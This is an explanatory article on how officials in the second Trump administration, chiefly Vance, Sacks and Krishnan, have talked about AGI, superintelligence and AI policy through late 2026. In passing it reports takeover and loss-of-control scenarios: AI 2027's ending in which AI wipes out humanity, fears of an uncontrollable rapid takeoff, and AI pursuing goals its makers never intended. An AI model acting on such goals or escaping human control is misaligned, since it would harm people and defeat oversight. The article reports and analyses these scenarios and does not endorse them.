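# What officials in the second Trump administration have said about the arrival of AGI

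## Who the officials are and what AGI means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as a skilled person. OpenAI and some of its rivals set out to build it, and their leaders have said for years that it may come soon. Since Donald Trump began his second term as US president on 20 January 2025, his officials have had to decide how seriously to take that claim. It affects which chips and models American companies may sell abroad, how closely the government should test new models, and what it would mean to stay ahead of China. Some officials have said that AGI is not close, while some staff expected AI to remake the economy within a few years. Trump has given all AI a name that specialists reserve for something stronger than AGI.

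### The terms

There is no agreed test for AGI, and the definition leaves room to argue about how many tasks count as "almost any" and how good the skilled person is. Superintelligence is a higher bar, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, notes that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic define superintelligence slightly differently, but that it usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

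Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy or the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it counts as AGI. A system that could do scientific research but was bad at most office work might still qualify. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, used the term in June 2026 to explain why he was joining OpenAI. In Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), he credits the company with many of the breakthroughs "on the path to transformative AI".

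Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces more capable AI. A laboratory uses its current model to write code and run experiments. The next model is a better researcher, so it may shorten the wait for the one after it. If the first generation takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations fits inside two years, whereas ten generations take ten years if each takes twelve months. Better research ability tends to shorten the wait, while harder problems and shortages of chips and electricity tend to lengthen it.

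A rapid takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within months or a few years, driven by recursive self-improvement. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of such a process if nothing constrains it. But a person can expect AGI within two years and still reject the idea of a rapid takeoff because they think progress will stay steady and several companies will keep pace with one another.

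Two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether AGI is near. Suppose two officials read a test report showing that a model can do 80 out of 100 professional tasks as well as a skilled person, up from 60 for its predecessor a year earlier. One takes "almost any" to mean 90 tasks, assumes progress will continue at the same rate, and concludes that AGI is six months away. The other takes it to mean 99 and looks at what the model still fails at, such as running a project for months, learning an employer's unwritten habits, and noticing that a client has asked for the wrong thing. He thinks the model learned the easy tasks first and the rest will take a decade.

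Two people can accept every number in the same report, yet one will tell an interviewer that AGI is near and the other that it is not. Time will settle the argument about the remaining tasks, but where to set the threshold for AGI is a choice about how to use the word. A remark about AGI is therefore much more informative when the speaker gives a date or says what would count as AGI.

### The officials

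Trump and his vice president, JD Vance, took office on 20 January 2025. Two men from Silicon Valley did much to shape their early AI agenda.

The better known is David Sacks, a venture capitalist. Trump named him White House "AI and crypto czar" on 5 December 2024 (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*). His formal title was Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. He served as a special government employee, a status that federal rules limit to 130 days of work in any twelve months. On 26 March 2026 he said in a television interview that he had used up those days, according to Bose, a Reuters reporter.

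Sacks then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a committee of scientists and executives that makes recommendations. Trump had already picked him to lead the council in December 2024 (McKenzie, 2024). Accounts conflict over whether he also stayed on as czar. An unnamed senior adviser to the president said he would in Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*, but Sacks's own statement is better evidence. By June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described him as stepping back from daily involvement. His statements since late March 2026 are best read as those of an outside adviser with good access.

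Sriram Krishnan, formerly a general partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, worked alongside him. Trump announced Krishnan's appointment as senior policy advisor for AI in December 2024, according to NTD's *Former Musk Adviser Sriram Krishnan Leaving White House AI Role*. On 6 June 2026 Krishnan said he would leave at the end of the month, but gave no reason. Miami Herald's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* reported that his last day was expected to be in late June. Axios reported that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was carrying on the two men's work inside the White House.

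Michael Kratsios is the president's science adviser and directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Senate confirmed him as director in March 2025. He was the country's chief technology officer in Trump's first term and now co-chairs PCAST with Sacks. Ball worked in Kratsios's office as senior policy adviser for AI from April to August 2025, and has since written a great deal about AI as a former official.

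The people who came to the fore in 2026 hold economic and security posts:

- **Howard Lutnick** became Commerce Secretary in February 2025. His department runs export controls, the rules that require a licence to send chips, and since June 2026 some AI models, abroad.
- **Scott Bessent** became Treasury Secretary in January 2025. He does not oversee AI testing, but companies and banks took their worries about it to him.
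- **Susie Wiles**, a political strategist, has been White House chief of staff since January 2025 and had little to do with daily AI policy before 2026.
- **Pete Hegseth** took over the Pentagon in January 2025. **Emil Michael**, its chief technology officer, followed in May.
- **Sean Cairncross** became National Cyber Director in August 2025.
- **Jay Clayton**, previously the US attorney for the Southern District of New York, is director of national intelligence and oversees 18 agencies.

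Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was the last of these officials to take up his post. The Senate confirmed him 51 to 47 on 28 July 2026 (ABC News, *Senate votes to confirm Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence*, 2026), and he took the oath in early August. On 4 October Trump put him in charge of a new task force on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force", which reports to Trump and Wiles. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story, lists Michael among the members. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) adds Vance and Bessent.

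None of these jobs requires forecasting AGI. A Treasury secretary can spend months studying what a new AI model might do to banks without forming a view on when AGI will arrive.

### January 2025 and "AI dominance"

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. Among other things, Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it along with many other Biden orders, according to the notes to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. On 23 January, he signed a new order on AI.

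Later accounts tend to treat these steps as one. The Information's *Trump's AI Agenda Collides With Reality* says the 23 January order revoked many of Biden's efforts. That fairly describes the order's effect on the agencies, but Biden's main AI order had already been revoked, and his order on AI infrastructure remained in force until July.

The new order was the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its title and opening paragraph refer to leadership, but in Section 2 Trump used stronger language, making it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

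"Dominance" appears only once in the order, in the policy statement in section 2, but the order's main instructions all refer to that policy. Section 4 gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan to achieve "the policy set forth in section 2". Section 5 told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the policy, so agencies had to judge their own rules against it. The section also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda to fit the policy.

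Trump used similar language elsewhere. His order re-establishing PCAST, also from January 2025, called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). On 23 July 2025, the day the White House unveiled its AI Action Plan, he signed an order on speeding up permits for data centres, which hailed a golden age of "technological dominance". Another order he signed that day, on exporting American AI, promised to secure that dominance. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, was still using the word in June 2026, when he praised Krishnan for helping to "cement American dominance in technology and innovation", according to PYMNTS's *Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishan Departs*.

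Officials also kept using the older word, "leadership". That same month, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on a cybersecurity order, referred to the United States remaining "the global leader in AI innovation". Officials seem to treat "dominance" and "leadership" as interchangeable.

Neither word has a defined measure. The January order sets no level of capability, market share or military advantage at which the United States would count as dominant. It uses the broad definition of AI in existing federal law, which covers ordinary prediction software. It mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and is compatible with any view of when, or whether, AGI will arrive.

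### Forecasts, slogans and policies

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, preferably by some date, and it can turn out wrong. A slogan names a thing or rallies people to it, and a policy tells somebody to do something. Officials often produce all three within a few minutes. At the signing on 23 January 2025, Trump asked Sacks whether the order would take the country to the forefront. "Absolutely," Sacks answered, according to The Information. "We got to win." The order was a policy, and "We got to win" was a slogan. "Absolutely" was the nearest thing to a forecast, but it concerned America's place in the race, and Sacks didn't say what the race would lead to.

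It is just as easy to read too much into praise for the technology. At a dinner for technology executives on 4 September 2025, Trump told his guests that they were leading "a revolution in business and in genius" (American Presidency Project, *Remarks Prior to a Dinner for Technology Business Leaders*, 2025). The remark shows enthusiasm but contains no testable prediction.

"Super intelligence" is the hardest term to interpret. Trump has disliked the word "artificial" since at least July 2025, when he wanted to rename the technology (Firstpost, *'It's pure genius': Trump wants to rename 'artificial intelligence' because*, 2025). In September 2026 he ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of AI (Walker, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, 22 September 2026). Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, writes that Trump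 and technology executives wanted to change how the public sees an unpopular product. Under the specialists' definition, the order would instead amount to an official announcement that machines had overtaken the best human minds.

Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, describes how far the habit of calling AI "super intelligence", or "SI", had spread by 13 November 2026. With every flight in the United States grounded, a reporter asked the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether an AI error might be the cause. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," Mullin replied, then said he could not rule anything out. He was using "SI" as another name for AI, not claiming that AI was superhuman. Trump made the name's meaning a little less clear on 4 December, when he defended it as "a much more accurate term". That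 is at least an opinion about how capable AI already is, but he did not say when it reached that level or how to test for it.

Inferring a belief from a policy is risky too. Trump's July 2025 order on permits favours data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. An official might want these built quickly because they expected AGI in 2028, or only because they expected high demand for cloud computing. Either expectation could also explain Trump's June 2026 directive telling the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). His order on AI oversight, dated 2 June 2026 (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order*, 2026), is better evidence of worry about AI, but a person can worry about the models of 2026 without expecting AGI.

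The table lists the main speeches and orders.

| Date | Speech or order |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's 2023 order on AI |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs the order that makes "global AI dominance" US policy |
| 11 February 2025 | Vance speaks at the AI summit in Paris |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan; Trump signs orders on data centres and AI exports |
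| 4 September 2025 | Trump hosts technology executives at dinner |
| 24 November 2025 | Trump launches the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme for AI in science |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs an order on AI oversight |
| June 2026 | Trump signs a memorandum on AI in national security |
| September 2026 | Trump orders agencies to say "super intelligence" |
| 4 October 2026 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force under Clayton |

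## JD Vance: opportunity before safety, and later worries

On 11 February 2025, three weeks after taking office, JD Vance told foreign leaders at the AI Action Summit in Paris how the new administration saw AI. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the summit with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. Britain had begun the series in 2023 with an AI Safety Summit. Vance opened by saying he had not come to talk about AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple ...", but about "AI opportunity". The transcript, Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), runs to about 2,400 words and does not contain "AGI" or "superintelligence".

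### The Paris speech

Vance complained that conferences on new technology tended to be "too self-conscious, too risk averse", and set out four priorities. The administration would keep American AI "the gold standard, worldwide" and make the United States the preferred partner of other countries and businesses. It would oppose "excessive regulation", which could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". It would keep AI free from ideological bias and stop anyone from turning American AI into a tool of authoritarian censorship. And it would ensure that AI created jobs in the United States.

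Vance said that those "most aggressively demanding" heavy regulation were very often companies that already had an advantage in the market. When "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, governments ought to ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. He gave the example of European privacy law, under which he said small firms face endless legal costs or the risk of huge fines, and some simply block users in the European Union. A large company can spread the same legal costs over far more customers, so a costly new rule may leave it with fewer competitors.

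This is an argument about motives. A company can profit from a safety rule and still be right about the danger, just as an established drug maker can gain from expensive trials that also protect patients. Vance presented his suspicion as a question to ask about each proposal, and he did not accuse AI companies of inventing risks. In Paris, he also didn't extend the suspicion to their forecasts of AGI.

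His firmest prediction was about workers. He said AI "is not going to replace human beings" and then that it "will never replace human beings." Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with AGI, which could take over a great many jobs. He may have meant something weaker. He had just thanked Modi for a point about work, and he went on to say that industry leaders "miss the point" when they talk about replacing workers. Later in the speech he was more careful, saying that "the most immediate applications of AI almost all involve supplementing, not replacing" what people do, which leaves open the possibility that later applications will replace people.

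Vance spoke of the prospect of "a new industrial revolution" on a par with the steam engine or Bessemer steel. That is close to the definition of transformative AI, so it is fair to say he thought transformative AI was possible, even though he said nothing about AGI. He gave no date for this revolution and warned that it would "never come to pass" if overregulation deterred innovators. Steam engines took many decades to change the British economy, so the comparison suits a slow transformation at least as well as a fast one. The only dated forecast in the speech was an estimate he cited that AI spending would reach about $700 billion in 2028, over half of which he expected to go to the United States.

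He also said that AI "cannot take off" until the world builds the energy infrastructure to support it. He was referring to the industry's shortage of electricity, not to a rapid takeoff in the sense AI specialists use.

About halfway through the speech, Vance said that the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He closed with a story about holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword the day before. Such weapons are "dangerous in the wrong hands", he said, but in the right hands they are tools for liberty and prosperity. He said that people might think of AI as dangerous too, but that holding back on it would endanger the project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun. He added that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window", "but focus matters".

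Vance's comparison of AI to a sword reflects how he thinks about its risks. A sword has no aims of its own, and the harm it does depends on who holds it. The dangers he named in Paris all involved people misusing AI. He said authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence, and that the administration would stop adversaries from acquiring capabilities "that threaten all of our people". He also warned that large companies might use AI to censor their users or control their thoughts. He did not mention the possibility that worries many safety researchers most, that a very capable AI might pursue goals its makers never intended.

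### The Douthat interview

That possibility came up three months later in Rome, where Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at the *New York Times*, interviewed Vance after the inaugural mass of Pope Leo XIV. Douthat published the conversation on 21 May 2025. His previous guest had been Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Douthat introduced him in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025) with questions about machine superintelligence and whether humanity would survive it. Kokotajlo is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and reaches superintelligence around the end of that year. In one ending, the United States keeps racing China and the AI wipes out humanity. In the other, the leading American company slows down long enough to build systems it can control.

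In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), Douthat asked Vance how likely it was that AI would bring a profound economic revolution while Trump was in office. Vance replied that people in the 1970s had predicted cash machines would put hundreds of thousands of bank tellers out of work, but that the country now had more tellers than when the machines arrived, doing slightly different and more productive work.

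The example is weaker than it sounds. Teller numbers did grow for decades after the first cash machines, but they have fallen a long way since about 2010, as customers moved to banking on their phones. A cash machine also does only one part of a teller's job, while AGI could do most of the rest too, including the new tasks that tellers took up when machines began handing out cash. The analogy works only if AI stays well short of AGI throughout the forecast period.

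Douthat remarked that Vance was predicting slower change than other people were. "Well, I think it's a relatively slow pace of change," Vance replied. This was the closest he came in the interview to giving a view on timing, and someone who expected AGI within two or three years would probably not have said it. But they were discussing jobs, and he gave no dates. Employment can change slowly even if AI improves quickly, because companies can take years to reorganise around it.

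Vance said he "really" worried about "pretty much everything non-economic". He said young people were dating less and growing more isolated, and that AI might make this worse. He pictured millions of American teenagers talking to chatbots that did not act in their best interests, and finding other people less satisfying than chatbots designed to hold their attention. He had raised the subject with the Pope that day. He also said that "we could wake up very soon in a world where there is no cybersecurity" and where the idea of a safe bank account was a relic, and he feared that AI might disrupt communications in space.

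Vance then brought up Kokotajlo's work. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," he told Douthat, adding that he had not listened to the episode. He almost certainly meant *AI 2027*, though he did not name it. He had just said "I'm worried about this stuff", but he had been describing hacking and trouble in space. The exchange shows that by May 2025 he had come across a detailed argument that superintelligence might be less than three years away. He didn't say whether he found the argument convincing, but his reply about the pace of change suggests that he did not accept it.

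In his last question on AI, Douthat asked Vance whether the US government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He set aside "the ultimate Skynet scenario", a reference to the computer network in the *Terminator* films that turns nuclear weapons on humanity. Vance said he did not know whether it could. He said that if the United States paused and the People's Republic of China did not, Americans might find themselves "all sort of enslaved to PRC-mediated AI".

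Whether the United States should pause alone depends on which danger is greater. Pausing alone is a mistake if the main risk is that China will use powerful AI against the United States, even if a joint pause would be sensible. But if the main risk is that nobody can control the AI, staying ahead offers little protection, because an American system that escapes control is no better for Americans than a Chinese one. Douthat had asked about loss of control, and Vance answered by talking about the danger from China. He left the matter open and did not say he would refuse a pause if China agreed to one. His answer also implies that AI could become powerful enough for one country to dominate another with it, unless he meant "enslaved" only as a figure of speech.

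Vance ended by saying that the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership", at least on the full scale that the changes from AI would demand, and that he hoped Pope Leo would provide it.

Vance discussed AI again in July 2025 on *All-In*, the podcast that David Sacks co-hosts. The running order of the podcast's *Winning the AI Race* has no heading for AGI. It lists about three minutes on AI policy, three on competition and trade with China, more than five on jobs, and four on diplomacy in "a multipolar world" once AI is in use at scale. The hosts' heading for the diplomacy segment implies that several powers will have advanced AI, rather than one country winning the race outright.

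### The April 2026 call

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company withheld it from general release. That month, after a White House briefing, Vance spoke by phone to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk, and the chief executives of Google and Microsoft. Scott Bessent, Sean Cairncross and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, were also on the call. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026), in the *Wall Street Journal*, describes Vance as alarmed. He said that such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants through cyberattacks that local governments had no means of handling. "We all need to work together on this," he told the executives. The quotation comes from unnamed people familiar with the call, so it is less certain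 than his words in Paris or Rome.

There may have been two calls. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), relaying a CNBC report of 10 April, places a similar conversation a week before Anthropic released the model. It lists the heads of the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike among the participants and does not mention Musk. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* dates the call with Musk to the week, presumably some time after the release, when Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users had got into Mythos through an outside vendor. If both are right, Vance was already questioning the companies about hacking before Mythos came out.

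TheWrap calls Vance a former champion of Trump's push for deregulation, and Ramkumar and colleagues see his concern as part of a wider White House shift away from talk of winning the race and removing barriers. In Paris he had told governments to be suspicious when a massive incumbent asked for safety rules, but now he was asking the incumbents for help with safety. He had voiced the same fear to Douthat eleven months earlier, when he described a world without cybersecurity and with unsafe bank accounts. By April 2026 he was worried about a particular model that was already finding security flaws.

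The call also fit Vance's role, which Ramkumar and colleagues describe as that of an intermediary between technology companies and the administration. He had helped negotiate the deal over TikTok's American business, and in 2025 he carried messages between supporters of a ban on state AI laws and the Trump allies fighting it. He would have been a natural person to make such a call even if his view of AI had hardly changed. In the accounts, he doesn't talk about AGI or about what models might do after Mythos.

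### Warfare and "spiritual dark energy"

On 28 May 2026 Vance gave the commencement address at the US Air Force Academy in Colorado Springs. He said technology was changing faster than military institutions were used to (PBS, *Watch live*, 2026). He urged the graduates to "use technology to make you better" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Vance to USAFA Grads*) but "never submit to it" (The Independent, *JD Vance chest bumps graduating air force cadets*, 2026). He said his biggest worry about AI was how it would change warfare, a change he thought was inevitable and good only in some ways. But he told the graduates that if future wars were to live up to their ancestors' moral values, "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines".

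Speaking to new Air Force officers, Vance drew on the encyclical that Pope Leo had published that week, which called on society to "disarm" AI and keep it from "dominating humanity". He endorsed the idea that people cannot outsource their "most important moral decisions to digital technology", according to Air Force Times' *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making* (2026). A year earlier, he had told Douthat that he hoped the Church would lead on AI.

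Vance argued for keeping a human in charge of killing because a person with a conscience ought to answer for a death, however good the machine's judgement is. Americans wage war "justly", he said, and it is the people in uniform who make sure that heart and conscience have a place in it. Unlike the concern that machines make mistakes, this reason does not weaken as the machines improve. Someone could hold it whether they expected AI to stall in 2026 or to surpass every general by 2030, so we can infer very little from it about how capable Vance expects AI to become.

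It is also unclear how much the principle affects policy. NBC News' *Vance warns AI shouldn't outrank humans in war* (2026) discusses the speech alongside Pete Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic, which had resisted the administration's attempt to lift limits on the military use of its products, including in lethal autonomous weapons. Such weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. A remark in a graduation speech is not an order to the Pentagon, and Vance's standard looks stricter than the one the Pentagon was asking Anthropic to accept.

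In September, the Christian broadcaster Bryce Crawford asked Vance about the end times on his podcast. Vance said he was unsure whether they had arrived but would be "not shocked if the Antichrist was walking among us". He also said there was "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies. He mentioned a burial ceremony for a retired AI model. According to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026), he may have been referring to a funeral that fans held in 2025 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. He called asking an AI for marital advice "kind of satanic".

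Both examples concern how people treat AI, either mourning it as if it had been alive or confiding in it instead of another person. They fit with his worry about teenagers and chatbots. He could find a funeral for a chatbot disturbing without thinking the chatbot was especially clever, and it may disturb him more if he thinks the chatbot was never alive.

### A change of mind, or a longer list of fears

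In mid-September 2026, Vance rejected calls to slow AI down, told Americans that they "should not be scared", and described AI companies' requests for regulation as a "Trojan horse", as Sunil (2026) reports in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*. Five months after the call, he was again making his Paris argument about incumbents. These statements make it hard to argue that Vance, having dismissed the dangers in February 2025, changed his mind about how powerful AI would become when he saw what Mythos could do.

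At the end of the month, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026), he dismissed the fear that AI could become a Skynet that seized nuclear weapons and unleashed killer robots, but warned that frontier models already posed significant cybersecurity risks. This is his plainest statement about AI taking control, and it fits the image of the sword, because he fears what people will do with AI rather than what AI will do by itself. It still isn't a view on AGI, since a person can expect AGI by 2028 and be confident that it will follow instructions.

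A more cynical explanation is that Vance says what suits him politically. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, calls Vance's position a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism. This explanation has some merit, because Vance has stressed different worries to different audiences. He told a Catholic columnist that he worried most about the isolation of the young, told air force cadets that he worried most about warfare, and talked to a Christian podcaster about satanic influences. But it does not account for his fear of hacking, which he raised unprompted with Douthat and pressed on a private call with no voters listening.

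The evidence up to the autumn of 2026 suggests that Vance has long feared particular harms from AI but has taken no position on AGI. In Paris and Rome he didn't say when AGI would arrive or what would count as it, and his reported remarks in 2026 don't answer either question.

Vance does seem to have changed his view of what AI will mean for workers, though. In Paris he expected it to bring them higher wages and better benefits, and in Rome he said he was optimistic about its economic effects. Later, in a speech at Samford University in Alabama, he warned that advances in AI could leave Americans as something like wage slaves in their own country, according to the Russian news site Infox.ru's *Вэнс* (2026). The Russian state agency РИА Новости, in *Вэнс предупредил, что ИИ может превратить американцев в "наемных рабов"* (2026), reported on 1 December that he had contrasted AI's economic benefits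 with the danger of extreme wealth inequality.

Vance spoke of "superintelligence" in that speech, but Infox.ru notes that this is Trump's name for AI, so the word is weaker evidence of what Vance expects than the warning itself. AI that only helped bank tellers and truck drivers do their jobs better would be unlikely to reduce them to servitude. Either Vance now expects AI to do much more of people's work than he did in 2025, or he has become less confident that the companies that own it will share the gains.

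## David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan: AGI is not imminent

Unlike Vance, David Sacks took a position on AGI and gave his reasons. On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". "Doomer" is a dismissive word for people who think advanced AI may cause catastrophe. Sriram Krishnan, his White House colleague, soon made a stronger claim.

### The argument of the August 2025 post

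Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints the post in full. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People who forecast a rapid takeoff to AGI expected the leading model to improve itself, leave its rivals "in the dust" and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence".
2. If that were happening, rival companies could not keep overtaking the leader.
3. They do keep overtaking it. The leading models also get similar scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, and they are becoming more specialised.
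4. So the forecasts were wrong.
5. Models cannot set their own objectives, and people have to give them context, prompt them heavily and check what they produce.
6. So "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself".

The first two steps depend on how self-improvement is supposed to work. Suppose two companies are three months apart, their first generation of AI takes twelve months to build, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. After 18 months the leader has finished two generations and its rival one. After 23 and a half months the leader has finished five and the rival only two. The three-month lead has put the leader three generations ahead, although the companies looked evenly matched for most of the race.

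Nothing like this had happened by August 2025. Sacks wrote that companies continued to "leapfrog each other with their latest versions", and that models were developing different strengths in coding, maths and personality. He was right that no model had pulled far ahead, but AGI does not require one to, and close competition now may not rule out a rapid takeoff later. His evidence was about takeoff, but by the end of the post he applied it to AGI in general.

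The word "overhyped" is also vague. It means that people expect too much, and someone who expects AGI in 2032 could still say it. Sacks gave no date in the post and did not say what would count as AGI.

In his fifth step, Sacks wrote that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objective function, the quantity that a system tries to increase, such as the score in a video game. If so, that may reassure anyone who fears an AI with its own ambitions, but it has little bearing on whether AGI is near. AGI is a matter of skill, and a system can be skilled without setting its own goals, just as an accountant can be skilled while working only on what her clients send her.

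The claim about prompting and checking is more relevant. A system that needs a person to check every step cannot yet do that person's job. Sacks borrowed the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan's description of AI as "middle-to-middle" rather than end-to-end, meaning that a person begins the task, AI does some of the work in between, and a person finishes it. This fairly described how most businesses used AI in 2025, but it was the part of the argument most likely to go out of date, because AI companies were trying to build agents that could work for longer without help.

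On jobs, Sacks repeated the saying that the threat to a worker is "someone who uses AI better than you", not AI itself. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, contrasted this with a survey by the employment consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which found that layoffs had jumped by 140% in July 2025, with nearly half connected to AI and "technological updates". A single month's figures are weak evidence for either side, particularly as an employer may find it more flattering to blame technology than poor sales.

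Sacks qualified his opening line. He saw "strong improvement in quality, usability, and price/performance" and called it great engineering that people should celebrate, but not "the stuff of apocalyptic pronouncements". "Oppenheimer has left the building," he wrote. He said the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", and near the end he repeated that there was "no guarantee" that capabilities would stay spread among many companies. He thought the market might shrink to a few players once the investment boom ended, which would happen through ordinary business failures and not through self-improving AI.

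### Five companies, open models and the fear of "Orwellian outcomes"

Sacks called the state of AI in August 2025 "Goldilocks", meaning just right. He said five major American companies were competing hard on frontier models, the most capable general models of the time. He did not name them, and Lichtenberg notes that at least eight could have qualified: Meta, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Apple, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. The argument depends only on there being several strong rivals.

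He expected competition to help the United States win the AI race and to keep power dispersed. He quoted Srinivasan's prediction of "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions" instead of one dominant AGI that turns everyone into paperclips. The paperclips come from a thought experiment in which a superintelligence told to make paperclips uses up the whole world. Srinivasan envisioned powerful AIs of about equal strength competing with each other, all directed by people.

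Sacks also saw "a major role for open source" models, which anyone can download and run. He estimated that they offered 80–90% of the capability of the best models for 10–20% of the cost. A bank might accept a slightly weaker model that it could adapt and run on its own computers. He noted that China had "gone all-in" on such models, and he wanted more American companies to make them, as OpenAI had just done. He expected start-ups to build products for particular trades on top of the general models, so that no "single superintelligence" would capture all the value.

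Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* took the main message to be that the fear of one model dominating the others now looked far-fetched. It also warned that early leaders in technology can lose to a company that does not exist yet, as the first search engines lost to Google. That is a reason to doubt that the same five companies would stay ahead, but it somewhat supports Sacks's case against a permanent winner.

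In the post, Sacks also warned of a disaster, though a different one from the doomers'. He wrote that "the most likely dystopian outcome with AI" was an alliance of corporate and state power, similar to what he thought the Twitter Files had exposed. These were internal documents that Elon Musk gave to several journalists after he bought Twitter in 2022, and Sacks read them as evidence that officials and the company's "Trust & Safety" staff had worked together to censor users. An AI that answers most people's questions would be a far more powerful censorship tool than a social network. Sacks argued that this kind of control gets harder when there are several strong companies, and that a market with one winner is more likely to produce "Orwellian outcomes".

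This fear explains much of what Sacks has since said about regulation. He worried about who would control AI, and to him an agency with the power to hold back models looked like half of the marriage he was warning about. Someone who mainly fears that nobody will be able to control a very capable AI may instead want the government to test each model and hold back the dangerous ones.

### The disappointment of GPT-5

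Sacks's timing helped him. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and many people expected its successor to be the next great leap, an expectation the company had encouraged. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, recalls that Sam Altman suggested in late 2024 that AGI might arrive in 2025, and wrote in January 2025, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI".

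Goldman writes that GPT-5 "landed with a thud". It offered incremental improvements and a router that chose which of several models should handle each request. If OpenAI had been pulling away from its rivals through self-improvement, people expected to see it in this release, but GPT-5 was roughly level with the other leading models. By then Altman was calling AGI "not a super-useful term". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had forecast AGI "within three to five years" in April, but was now urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Goldman lists Sacks among those who called AGI overhyped.

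Some of the disappointment came from the name. OpenAI had released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users already had much of the improvement before GPT-5 came out. OpenAI had also designed GPT-5 to be fairly cheap and quick to run, and held back an experimental model that had reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems a few weeks earlier. GPT-5 was therefore good evidence against AGI in 2025 but much weaker evidence about 2028.

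Tyler Cowen, the economist who posted Sacks's text on Marginal Revolution, liked GPT-5 but agreed with Sacks. He thought the model was evidence against the more extreme scenarios, "whether destructive or utopian". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, thought companies were talking less about AGI for tactical reasons. He told Goldman that they had found it smarter to discuss AGI "in private with their investors" and so avoid regulation. Tegmark was talking about Altman and OpenAI. Sacks was not selling a model, although he opposed much of the regulation that Tegmark wanted.

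### Krishnan: "effectively proven wrong"

Soon after the release of GPT-5, Krishnan wrote on X that the "notion of imminent AGI" had been "a distraction and harmful" and was by then "effectively proven wrong". He said he would write about it separately.

Krishnan went further than Sacks, who said that takeoff forecasts had failed so far and that AGI was overhyped, but that things could change. Krishnan said that the evidence had all but disproved imminent AGI, and he did not add that this could change. He also called the idea harmful. He did not say in the post whom it had harmed, but as a White House adviser he may well have been thinking of rules on models or chips that officials had written because they expected AGI soon.

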